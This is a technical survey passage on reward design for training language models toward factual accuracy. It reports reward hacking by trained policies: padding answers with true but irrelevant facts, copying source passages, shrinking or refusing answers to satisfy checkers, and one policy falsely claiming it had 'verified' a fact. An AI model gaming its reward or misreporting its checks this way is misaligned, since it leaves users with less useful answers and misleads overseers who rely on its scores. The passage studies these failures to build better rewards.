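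SAFE and VeriScore deal with short answers by adding a measure of quantity. They choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With precision P = F/T and recall R = F/K, capped at 1, the score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The choice of K can greatly change the score. *HalluLens* (2025) cites scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 when K was 64 because its answers contained fewer facts.

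Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each type of question, which was 21 for everyday requests for explanations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, a lower target. In both cases, the standard for a complete answer depends on how much other models wrote. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this penalizes a short, direct answer when other models give long ones. Evaluators may also explicitly ask for long answers. *FactAlign* (2024), following SAFE, asks for as many details and examples as possible in every test question.

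Counting supported claims doesn't measure whether they are relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a policy answers every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article. It would score very well on both precision and the number of supported claims.

A milder version appeared in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts on that subject. Each fact counted in full, though only the opening was about Wildes.

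### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues' reward for online training tries to address both problems. For an answer in the required format with F supported claims out of T, it is

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot b$$

where b is 1 if a judge considers the answer better than a reference response and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and general quality count beside precision. The reference response is not a stored correct answer. It is the starting model's own attempt at the question, so the third term asks only whether training has kept or improved the overall quality.

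The table compares three answers. The F₁@K column uses K = 21, and the last column uses the largest λ that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Supported claims | Precision, F/T | F₁@K | First term, F/(T+1) | Detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 20/26 = 0.77 | 0.30 |

The flawless short answer has the highest precision but the lowest first term. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also penalizes short answers. By the same calculation as before, another claim now raises the expected first term when p exceeds F/(T+1). The answer with two correct claims therefore gains from any added claim that has more than a 67% chance of being supported, whereas under plain precision it could never gain.

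The penalty shrinks quickly as answers get longer. The first term is 0.98 for fifty supported claims out of fifty and 0.99 for a hundred out of a hundred, so it gives the policy almost no incentive to go from fifty to a hundred. The detail term adds a small incentive to continue. For the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, when λ is 0.1, another claim is worth adding if it has at least about a 68% chance of being supported, down from 77% without the detail term. This encourages the policy to include claims that are less likely to be supported.

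A relevance weight of 0.1 is large on this scale. If λ is 0 and the judge rates only the two-claim answer above the reference, that answer's total rises from 0.67 to 0.77, the same as the total for the answer with 20 supported claims.

### Making the check fast enough

Tian and colleagues and *FLAME* could use slow checks because they finished checking before DPO training began. In online training, the policy cannot learn from an answer until that answer has been scored. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and checking those 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken 22 days.

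They reduced the average time to under five seconds without changing the steps. The original program extracts claims one sentence at a time and waits for each result. The new one sends all the sentences to the extracting model at once, runs the web searches in parallel and then checks all the claims in one batch. At five seconds each, the same 16,000 checks would take 22 hours even if run one after another.

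Reaching this speed took 32 H100 GPUs, which ran eight copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to extract and label claims. Chen and colleagues used the same number of GPUs for the training updates of an 8-billion-parameter policy. This hardware demand is one reason for checks that judge an answer as a whole, such as Binary RAR from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

### What training with this reward changed

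Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024. They had a larger model write 7,000 factual questions in the style of real user requests. For each of 3,000 of these questions, they sampled ten answers with written-out reasoning and fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest precision. They then trained one version of the fine-tuned model with DPO and others with GRPO on the remaining questions. Each DPO pair contrasted two answers of similar length whose precision differed by more than 0.1.

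The models were tested on six sets of questions that call for long answers, including biographies and prompts selected because models often get them wrong. The original VeriScore was used to measure precision and count supported claims. GPT-4o compared each of the trained model's answers with the starting model's answer to the same question, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. All figures are averages over the six sets.

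| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
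| GRPO, all three terms | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three terms, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained for precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and its supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the model improved more by dropping unsupported claims than by adding supported ones. The starting model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York included a founder's name and a figure of 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model's answer left out both and described the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city.

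Precision remained low on the harder sets. On biographies it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still had no support in the search results.

Removing the relevance term shows why a claim count is unsafe as a reward. With λ at 0.01, dropping that term raised precision from 67.1% to 74.5% and supported claims from 32.8 to 38.3, but lowered the win rate against the starting model from 51.8% to 36.9%. A developer who looked only at the claim checker's measures would have chosen this model, which ranked first in the study for precision and second for detail. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

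Training on precision alone, with λ and μ both set to 0, increased supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 rather than shortening the answers as expected. Perhaps this model could reach a high score more easily by stating safe general facts than by being brief. Both strategies raise the score by favoring easy claims, so which one the policy learns may depend on details such as the starting model and the questions.

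The precision-only run also helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward. DPO on pairs chosen for precision had a win rate of 37.8%, and GRPO with precision as its only reward had 43.5%. Adding the relevance term raised GRPO to 54.4%. So about 11 of the 16.6 points between DPO and the main model came from the relevance term, and at most 6 came from the change of algorithm. The gain in precision depended little on the algorithm or the relevance term, since DPO reached 67.8% precision.

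The relevance term is a judgment about which of two answers is better. The most useful model in the study therefore needed a preference as well as the factual check, though the preference came from a language model. Increasing the weight on detail reduced the influence of that preference. At λ = 0.1, the policy produced 44.2 supported claims per answer, and its win rate fell to 45.7%.

Chen and colleagues used versions of the same claim checker, VeriScore, for both training and testing, though the two versions ran on different language models. No people checked the results, and a policy that had learned to score well because of quirks specific to VeriScore would also do well on their test. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gain in a rerun with a tenth of the training, but this doesn't show whether the full training would have reproduced it.

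The reward also covers only the final answer. In the Bellevue example, the policy's reasoning included the hospital's address and a claim to have "verified it before", although the policy had no search tool. That claim did not affect the score, and such passages are not evidence that the model checked anything.

### Other ways to reward completeness

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA* tried two remedies for overly brief answers. One gave a reward of 1 when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found the new answer more informative than the model's answer from before reinforcement learning. This did not increase the number of claims. According to the paper, the earlier answers were long but full of errors, so the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones despite its instructions. The other remedy rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the earlier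 one. This made answers longer, but the experiments showed a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a list of required and optional points that an answer to the particular question should cover. For a question about Leon Wildes, general facts about immigration law would earn nothing. In the paper's experiments, strictly rewarding supported claims improved support but reduced coverage, and rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. A list of points measures completeness better than a count does, but it still needs a separate factual check.

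### Copying the source

Chen and colleagues' policy answered from memory, and only the checker saw the retrieved text. Many search engines and assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives retrieved passages along with the question and has to base its answer on them. A natural reward for RAG is the share of the answer's sentences that the passages support. Copying the passages is then another easy way for the policy to score well.

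Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, an October study of this reward, count a sentence as copied when at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more that also appear in the passages. They call the other sentences authored. Before training, the checker found 15.3% of the authored sentences of Qwen3.5-9B unsupported on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, compared with 4.2% of its copied ones. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts, the reward is

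$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With these figures, R is 0.847 for an answer with no copying and 0.958 for one that is entirely copied. The policy can therefore gain 0.11 by copying, without making any of its own sentences more reliable.

The model quickly learned to copy sentences during GRPO training. The share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. The share of known correct short answers that appeared in the model's text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The copied sentences were as reliable as their source passages, so the main problem was that the answers left out information they had previously included.

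The usual defences did not solve the problem. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model declined 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1%, and its answers still became shorter. Pham and colleagues point out that training still favours answers with higher rewards however strong the penalty is, so a stronger penalty reduces both the gaming and the improvement. Subtracting points for copied text cut copying to 11.8% of words, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions. The average reward was still 92%, so the checker must have accepted most of those refusals as supported.

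GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Suppose it compares two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied. The second has two supported sentences, neither copied, and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so their advantages are 1 and −1. Training then reinforces the copied sentence in the first answer and discourages the two supported sentences in the second.

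The repair that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences separately. A sentence earns credit only if it is authored, if the passages support it and if it says more than the question does. The last condition excludes sentences such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The checker tests for it by looking at whether the question alone supports the sentence. If the checker gives probability p that the passages support a sentence that meets the other two conditions, the credit is

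$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

This credit is 0 up to p = 0.5, then rises to 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The algorithm then compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences in all answers to the question. In the example, if the checker is certain about the four good sentences, each gets an advantage of 0.71, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one each get −1.41.

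Pham and colleagues trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions. At the median, ASC reduced the error rate of authored sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer by 46%. These figures come from a judge and a checker that were not used in training. Human annotators also checked a sample of authored sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions, without knowing which model had written what. They judged 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC.

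On three of the four models, a simpler sentence-by-sentence reward for support left fewer errors on average than ASC, but it increased copying in every test. ASC lowered the error rate while the policy wrote more in its own words. Two judges rated answers from the models trained with ASC about as good as those of the starting models and better than those of the other trained models.

Whether copying is a fault depends on the use. Someone looking up the wording of a law may want the exact text, and Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary support reward is suitable there. Their copying test compares only strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored, although ASC produced fewer near-copies than the starting model in 17 of 20 tests. ASC also gives the policy no credit for declining to answer. The trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the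 answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the starting model's refusal.

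## Long answers judged as a whole, and other cheaper checks

Claim-by-claim checking takes dozens of searches and judgments per answer. A judge could instead read the whole answer once and check it for contradictions with a few retrieved passages. In October 2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* turned this idea into the binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer earns 1 if the judge finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

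### One verdict for the whole answer

The researchers took their training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those that called for facts. They did all the web searching before training. For each prompt, they searched Google using the answer already in the collection, stored up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored chunks of text that best match the policy's new answer. The judge, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the answer and the chunks in one pass. This method processed answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

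The paper defines a correct answer as one that the evidence fully supports, but its instructions to the judge are more lenient. The judge is told to give a 1 even to an answer with information that the passages lack, as long as nothing in the answer conflicts with them. Of the three answers scored earlier, the one with 2 of 2 claims supported gets 1. The answers with 8 of 10 and 20 of 25 each get 0 if the passages contradict any of their unsupported claims, and 1 otherwise.

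In Song and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, most unsupported claims were ones the sources did not contradict, and Binary RAR does not penalize these. An invented story that Yo-Yo Ma kept bees as a boy passes because no biography denies it. The stored pages may let more such claims pass, since the researchers based their search on a different answer to the prompt. The further the policy's answer strays from what that answer covered, the less likely the pages are to contradict it.

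One reason to accept this weakness is that failed searches do no harm under binary RAR. When a search finds nothing relevant, binary RAR gives every answer in the group a 1, while a reward for supported claims penalizes true statements.

### Results on Qwen3

The researchers used GRPO to train two reasoning models released in 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They compared Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward and with a general judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10 without using documents. They also tried fine-tuning and DPO on answers that VeriScore had ranked.

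The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The long-form hallucination rate is the share of claims that retrieved text did not support, averaged over biographies and questions about other, often obscure, subjects. The short-form rate is the share of questions answered wrongly when the prompt allowed "I don't know", averaged over PopQA (facts about people and things) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model.

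| Training | Long-form hallucination rate | Short-form wrong answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, general judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training with the general judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1 points out of 10, so a policy could increase its reward far more by adding detail than by being accurate.

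Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only about three points on long answers from this model, though the gap was nine points for Qwen3-4B. The two differed more on AlpacaEval, where training with VeriScore lowered the score by 12.5 points and training with Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. But the comparison would have been fairer if the VeriScore baseline had included a term for relevance, which the paper's description doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues had already found that their policy's win rate fell without one.

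The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. So the policy mostly removed wrong or unsupported claims, about 16 per biography. This is better evidence than a rise in the training reward because, unlike the training judge, the test checked claims one at a time and counted unsupported ones as errors.

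On short questions, most of the improvement came from declining to answer. The trained model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all PopQA questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost the ability to answer the questions it declined.

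The claim that other skills survived needs a caveat, because the benchmarks used to test it also helped determine when training stopped. The researchers stopped a run when any of their ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, and they stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000.

### Does a yes-or-no reward resist hacking?

According to the paper, a binary reward resists hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. GRPO's arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose four answers are equally good, but noise in claim extraction gives them scores of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, which produces advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the policy learns whatever quirk of phrasing earned the 0.81. If a binary judge passes all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the noise.

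The same arithmetic means an isolated mistake by the judge heavily penalizes a good answer. The researchers sampled eight answers per prompt. If the judge wrongly fails one of eight good answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Hard topics can also yield no signal, because all eight answers may fail. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, this happens about two times in three.

The KL penalty does much of the work of keeping answers useful. If training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, the best possible policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

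$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A binary reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so passing answers keep the proportions they had in the starting model. With β at 0.001, that factor is so large that failing answers almost disappear. A fractional reward would instead keep shifting probability towards answers that score slightly higher.

This explains how a model can still answer questions after training with a reward that scores "I don't know" as highly as a right answer. For example, the starting model might give the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a wrong one 39% and "I don't know" 1%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the other two responses in the same ratio, the model is right 98% of the time. On a harder question, where the starting shares are 2%, 93% and 5%, it says "I don't know" 71% of the time.

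It also shows why a model is pushed to say less. Adding a claim can never improve an answer's chance of passing. If each claim has a 3% chance of conflicting with a passage, independently of the others, an answer with two claims passes 94% of the time and one with 25 claims passes 47% of the time. If a model writes a full biography 95% of the time, with a 4% chance of passing, and a two-sentence one 5% of the time, with an 80% chance, slightly more than half of the answers that pass are the short ones.

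The formula describes the result of perfect training. Real training uses a few samples at a time and can drift towards whichever passing answers it happens to sample, and the KL penalty limits this drift. In the paper's test with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy earned the reward with brief, empty answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. Oddly, the main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept its score, while the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003. The safe value probably depends on the model and on when training stops, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

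Three other variants suggest that a yes-or-no verdict is not enough by itself:

- One turned VeriScore into a binary reward by passing any answer with a score of at least 0.5. It remained sensitive to style, and the policy became less useful.
- Another kept the claim-by-claim method but counted only contradictions as errors. The policy responded with true statements that had little to do with the question.
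- The last asked the same judge for a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and the policy learned which styles it rated highly.

Only the design that judged each answer as a whole and gave a strict verdict avoided these problems. The evidence therefore supports that design, with a suitable KL penalty, more than it supports the broader claim about binary rewards.

### A rerun, and a method that labels its own reasoning

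*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, used both rewards as baselines for its own method. It scored long answers with F₁@K, which combines factual precision with a count of supported claims. The table gives averages over five test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | The paper's own method, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
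| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards produced scores within a point of each other on every model. Both improved Llama considerably, but neither made much difference to the two Qwen models on which Binary RAR had originally appeared so effective.

The change of measure doesn't explain this. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, where F is below the target K, the score simplifies to 2F/(T + K). With K at 20, going from 8.8 supported claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise the score from 0.35 to 0.51, but in the rerun, Qwen3-8B's score on biographies only went from 39.9 to 40.1. Different training prompts or settings may explain the discrepancy, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Still, only the original experiment has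 so far shown the large gain on Qwen3-8B.

The paper's own method, calibration-aware generation, teaches a reasoning model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable ones. It does this without a factual reward. To make the training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to check the claims in each step and marked a step as reliable if a large enough share of its claims were supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening anything that came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learned from these examples by ordinary fine-tuning. In a second stage, smaller models also learned from a larger trained one, which raised Qwen3-8B's average to 70.6.

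Switching labels from unreliable to reliable made the model's answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. Overall, the Qwen models' final answers shrank by 56% to 63%, while their reasoning shrank by at most 13%.

All the searching happens before training, so the finished model has only its own estimate of how reliable each step is. If it confidently labels a false step as reliable, nothing in the method stops that step from being included in the answer.

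### A checklist prepared in advance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also did their searching beforehand but kept a reward during training. They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, the version that has learned only to predict text. They then extracted the claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and trivia, they used the supported claims as a checklist for the question. They also used both the supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model, which scores any claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

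During training, a program compares the policy's answer with the checklist and counts the items it states correctly (C), contradicts (X) and omits (M). If s̄ is the truthfulness model's average score for the answer's claims, the factual part of the reward, with the weights that worked best, is

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C+X} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}$$

An answer that gets six of ten items right, contradicts two and omits two scores 0.6 on the first fraction and 0.75 on the second. If s̄ is 0.8, the total is 0.74. Smaller terms reward format and general quality and penalize excessive length.

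The first fraction rewards the policy for including facts, which Binary RAR does not do. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model. Precision and recall in the table come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, with recall measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The win rate is against the base model on LongFact, a different set of long-answer questions.

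| Factual reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both, weighted as above | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Used alone, the truthfulness model produced the familiar cautious policy, and the checklist did not improve precision. Together they raised precision by almost 12 points without reducing coverage. The high win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison is with a base model, which has had no training in answering questions and is easy to beat.

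A harder comparison started from a fine-tuned model and used FActScore with live searches as the reward. On LongWiki, that reward gave higher precision than the checklist method (64.7% against 59.7%) but much lower recall (47.2% against 66.3%). Adding a count of claims to the FActScore reward raised recall to 61.6%, closing most of the gap. Much of the checklist's advantage in recall therefore came from rewarding the number of claims, which a search-based reward can also do.

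The time saving is clearer. With the work run in parallel, scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. The scoring needed no searches. Preparation took 20 hours, but later runs can reuse the results.

The reward can detect an omission only if the base model mentioned the missing fact in one of its eight samples. The truthfulness model alone judges claims outside the checklist. It works without a reference document and was never trained on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, so it is least able to catch plausible inventions about obscure people. It also stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may learn to write the kind of claim the truthfulness model overrates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they count on the Wikipedia labels to limit this.

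### Checking only the likeliest error

An answer with thirty claims doesn't need thirty checks if a model can pick out the claims most likely to be wrong. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model, the critic, to find the claim most likely to be false, which FActScore then checks against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it is true, or does not appear in the answer, the rewards are reversed. Both models learn through repeated rounds of DPO, so the critic has to keep finding new kinds of error as the policy stops making the old ones.

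The critic's skill determines what the policy is rewarded for. For the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, a critic that picked claims at random would hit an unsupported one a fifth of the time, so the policy's average reward would be 0.8, the same as factual precision. A perfect critic would find an unsupported claim every time, so the reward would be 0, as under an all-or-nothing check. Training the critic moves the reward from factual precision towards the all-or-nothing check.

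Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using 120 people as subjects for training and 50 for testing. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which wrote eight sentences about each person. The full check is Tian and colleagues' method, which verifies every claim. ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preferences.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision | Checks during training |
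|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Full check | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic matched the full check with less than a fifth of the verification. Its two-point lead in precision is small for a test on biographies of 50 people, and FActScore was both the training check and the final measure. The saving should grow with the length of the biography, because the critic flagged four suspect claims in each one, however many claims it contained.

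A further experiment on Qwen3-4B shows why the critic has to keep learning. Factual precision was 82.5% with a frozen critic, slightly above the 81.7% with a trained one, but the policy reached that figure by writing less, with 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6. Late in training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic picked were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic, because the policy had learned to avoid the kinds of claims the frozen critic tended to pick. The final check also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

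An error that the critic doesn't flag goes unchecked, even if Wikipedia would have easily refuted it. This is a particular risk here because the critic and the policy started as copies of the same model, so they may share errors that the critic won't flag. The critic also can't flag missing facts. The fixed length of eight sentences limited how much the policy could gain by leaving facts out, but most questions don't come with such a limit.

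## Written principles as the reward: constitutions, rules and rubrics

*RLAC* used a critic to choose which claim to check and Wikipedia to decide whether it was true. Other methods give the judge a written standard instead of an encyclopedia. This can be a principle such as "choose the more honest answer", a set of rules, or a list of criteria for one question. Such standards are easy to write and cover qualities that nobody can look up, such as tact. How well they work for factual accuracy depends largely on whether they contain the facts.

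### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made so helpful that it would assist with almost anything.

In the first stage, the researchers gave this model prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. One prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer without it. In the new version, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The model can repeat the critique and revision, each time under a principle drawn at random. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the final revisions.

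In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge received both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question and picked the better answer. The researchers combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores single answers as an RLHF reward model does. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to raise that score. The policy's reward thus came from the preference model, which had learned to predict the judge's choices, and the judge never graded the policy's answers during training.

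The paper's appendix lists 16 principles for the judge. One mentions honesty: "choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The other 15 concern harm, ethics and tone. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested language models as potential judges on 438 pairs of answers. About half the pairs came from an earlier set covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other 217 were harder and mostly tested for subtle harms. Larger models picked the better answer more often, and they improved further when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

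Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper did not measure whether the assistants' factual statements became more accurate. Its results show that a model can apply a standard for harm, which is usually visible in the answer itself, but not how well it can apply a standard for truth.

### A standard without evidence

Truth is harder to cover with a written principle than harm is, and a distinction in Coyne's (2026) *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* explains why. Some annotators extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, so they mainly need to understand what the designers want. Others supply evidence about a fact, so they need some credential, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge. Coyne writes about people, but the distinction applies equally to a model acting as a judge. A principle about harm can give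 the judge most of what it needs, because the designers decide what counts as harm. "Choose the more honest answer" gives the judge a criterion, but the designers don't decide facts such as where Yo-Yo Ma was born, so the judge still needs evidence about them.

Suppose the policy usually gives Ma's birthplace as New York, where he grew up, and the judge learned the same mistake from similar text. If one sampled answer is Paris and the other is New York, the judge chooses New York. If it writes out its reasoning, the reasoning will look sound, because it correctly applies the principle that an honest assistant should not state a false birthplace. The error is in the judge's belief that Paris is false.

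Training then makes the mistake worse. If the judge picks New York over Paris in 80% of such comparisons, a preference model fitted to its choices scores New York higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of New York against Paris by e^13.9, or about a million. The critique stage could also introduce the error, because a model whose own answer is New York would replace Paris with it.

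Neither a clearer principle nor more principles would help. A large current model would know Ma's birthplace, but it can fail the same way on obscure facts, which are also the ones the policy most often gets wrong. The document-free judge in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on long answers, could not avoid this problem.

### What a judge can check by reading

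Some failures of honesty are visible in the text, so a judge can apply a written principle to them without an answer key. Contradictions are the clearest case. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a trained model's solution to a physics problem about a force acting around a circle. The model correctly calculates the work done as 2π. It then adds a "verification" in which it calls the force conservative and states that a conservative force does zero work around a closed path, but still concludes that the work is 2π.

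A contradiction proves that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one, so the policy can remove it by deleting the true statement. A check for contradictions also misses consistent errors, such as an answer that says throughout that Ma was born in New York.

A judge can also check whether an answer's confidence matches the grounds it gives. An answer fails this check if it describes a date as half-remembered and then states it as certain. The claim by Chen and colleagues' policy that it had "verified" something before also fails, provided the judge knows that the policy had no search tool. Testing whether claims stated with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time requires many questions with known answers, so a judge cannot do it by reading alone.

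A judge can easily tell when a figure has no cited source. If the prompt includes the cited passage, the judge can also check whether it supports the figure. But if the answer gives only a title and a page number, the judge may be unable to tell a real source from an invented one. In that case, a reward for including citations would also reward invented ones.

### Rules and separate preference models

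*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Sparrow, which made it easier to judge whether answers followed rules and had factual support. The researchers replaced the general idea of a good conversation with 23 rules, such as not claiming to be human, and asked raters whether an answer broke a particular rule. They trained a model on these ratings to predict violations and used its predictions in the reward. For factual questions, Sparrow could search Google and show the retrieved text beside its answer. Raters found its answers plausible and supported by that text 78% of the time.

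When the evidence is displayed, the rater compares the answer with it instead of recalling a fact. Sparrow relied on human raters, but a model can make the same comparison, as the claim checkers do.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks the standard down further, into yes-or-no propositions such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true of an answer. The reward adds these, with weights, to the score from a reward model for helpfulness:

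$$r = r_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

The researchers wrote rules that rank types of answer. For one kind of request, the ideal answer might be a short refusal with an apology and no lecture. They then fitted the weights on a small set of synthetic answers so that better types scored higher. The method scored 97.1 on their combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

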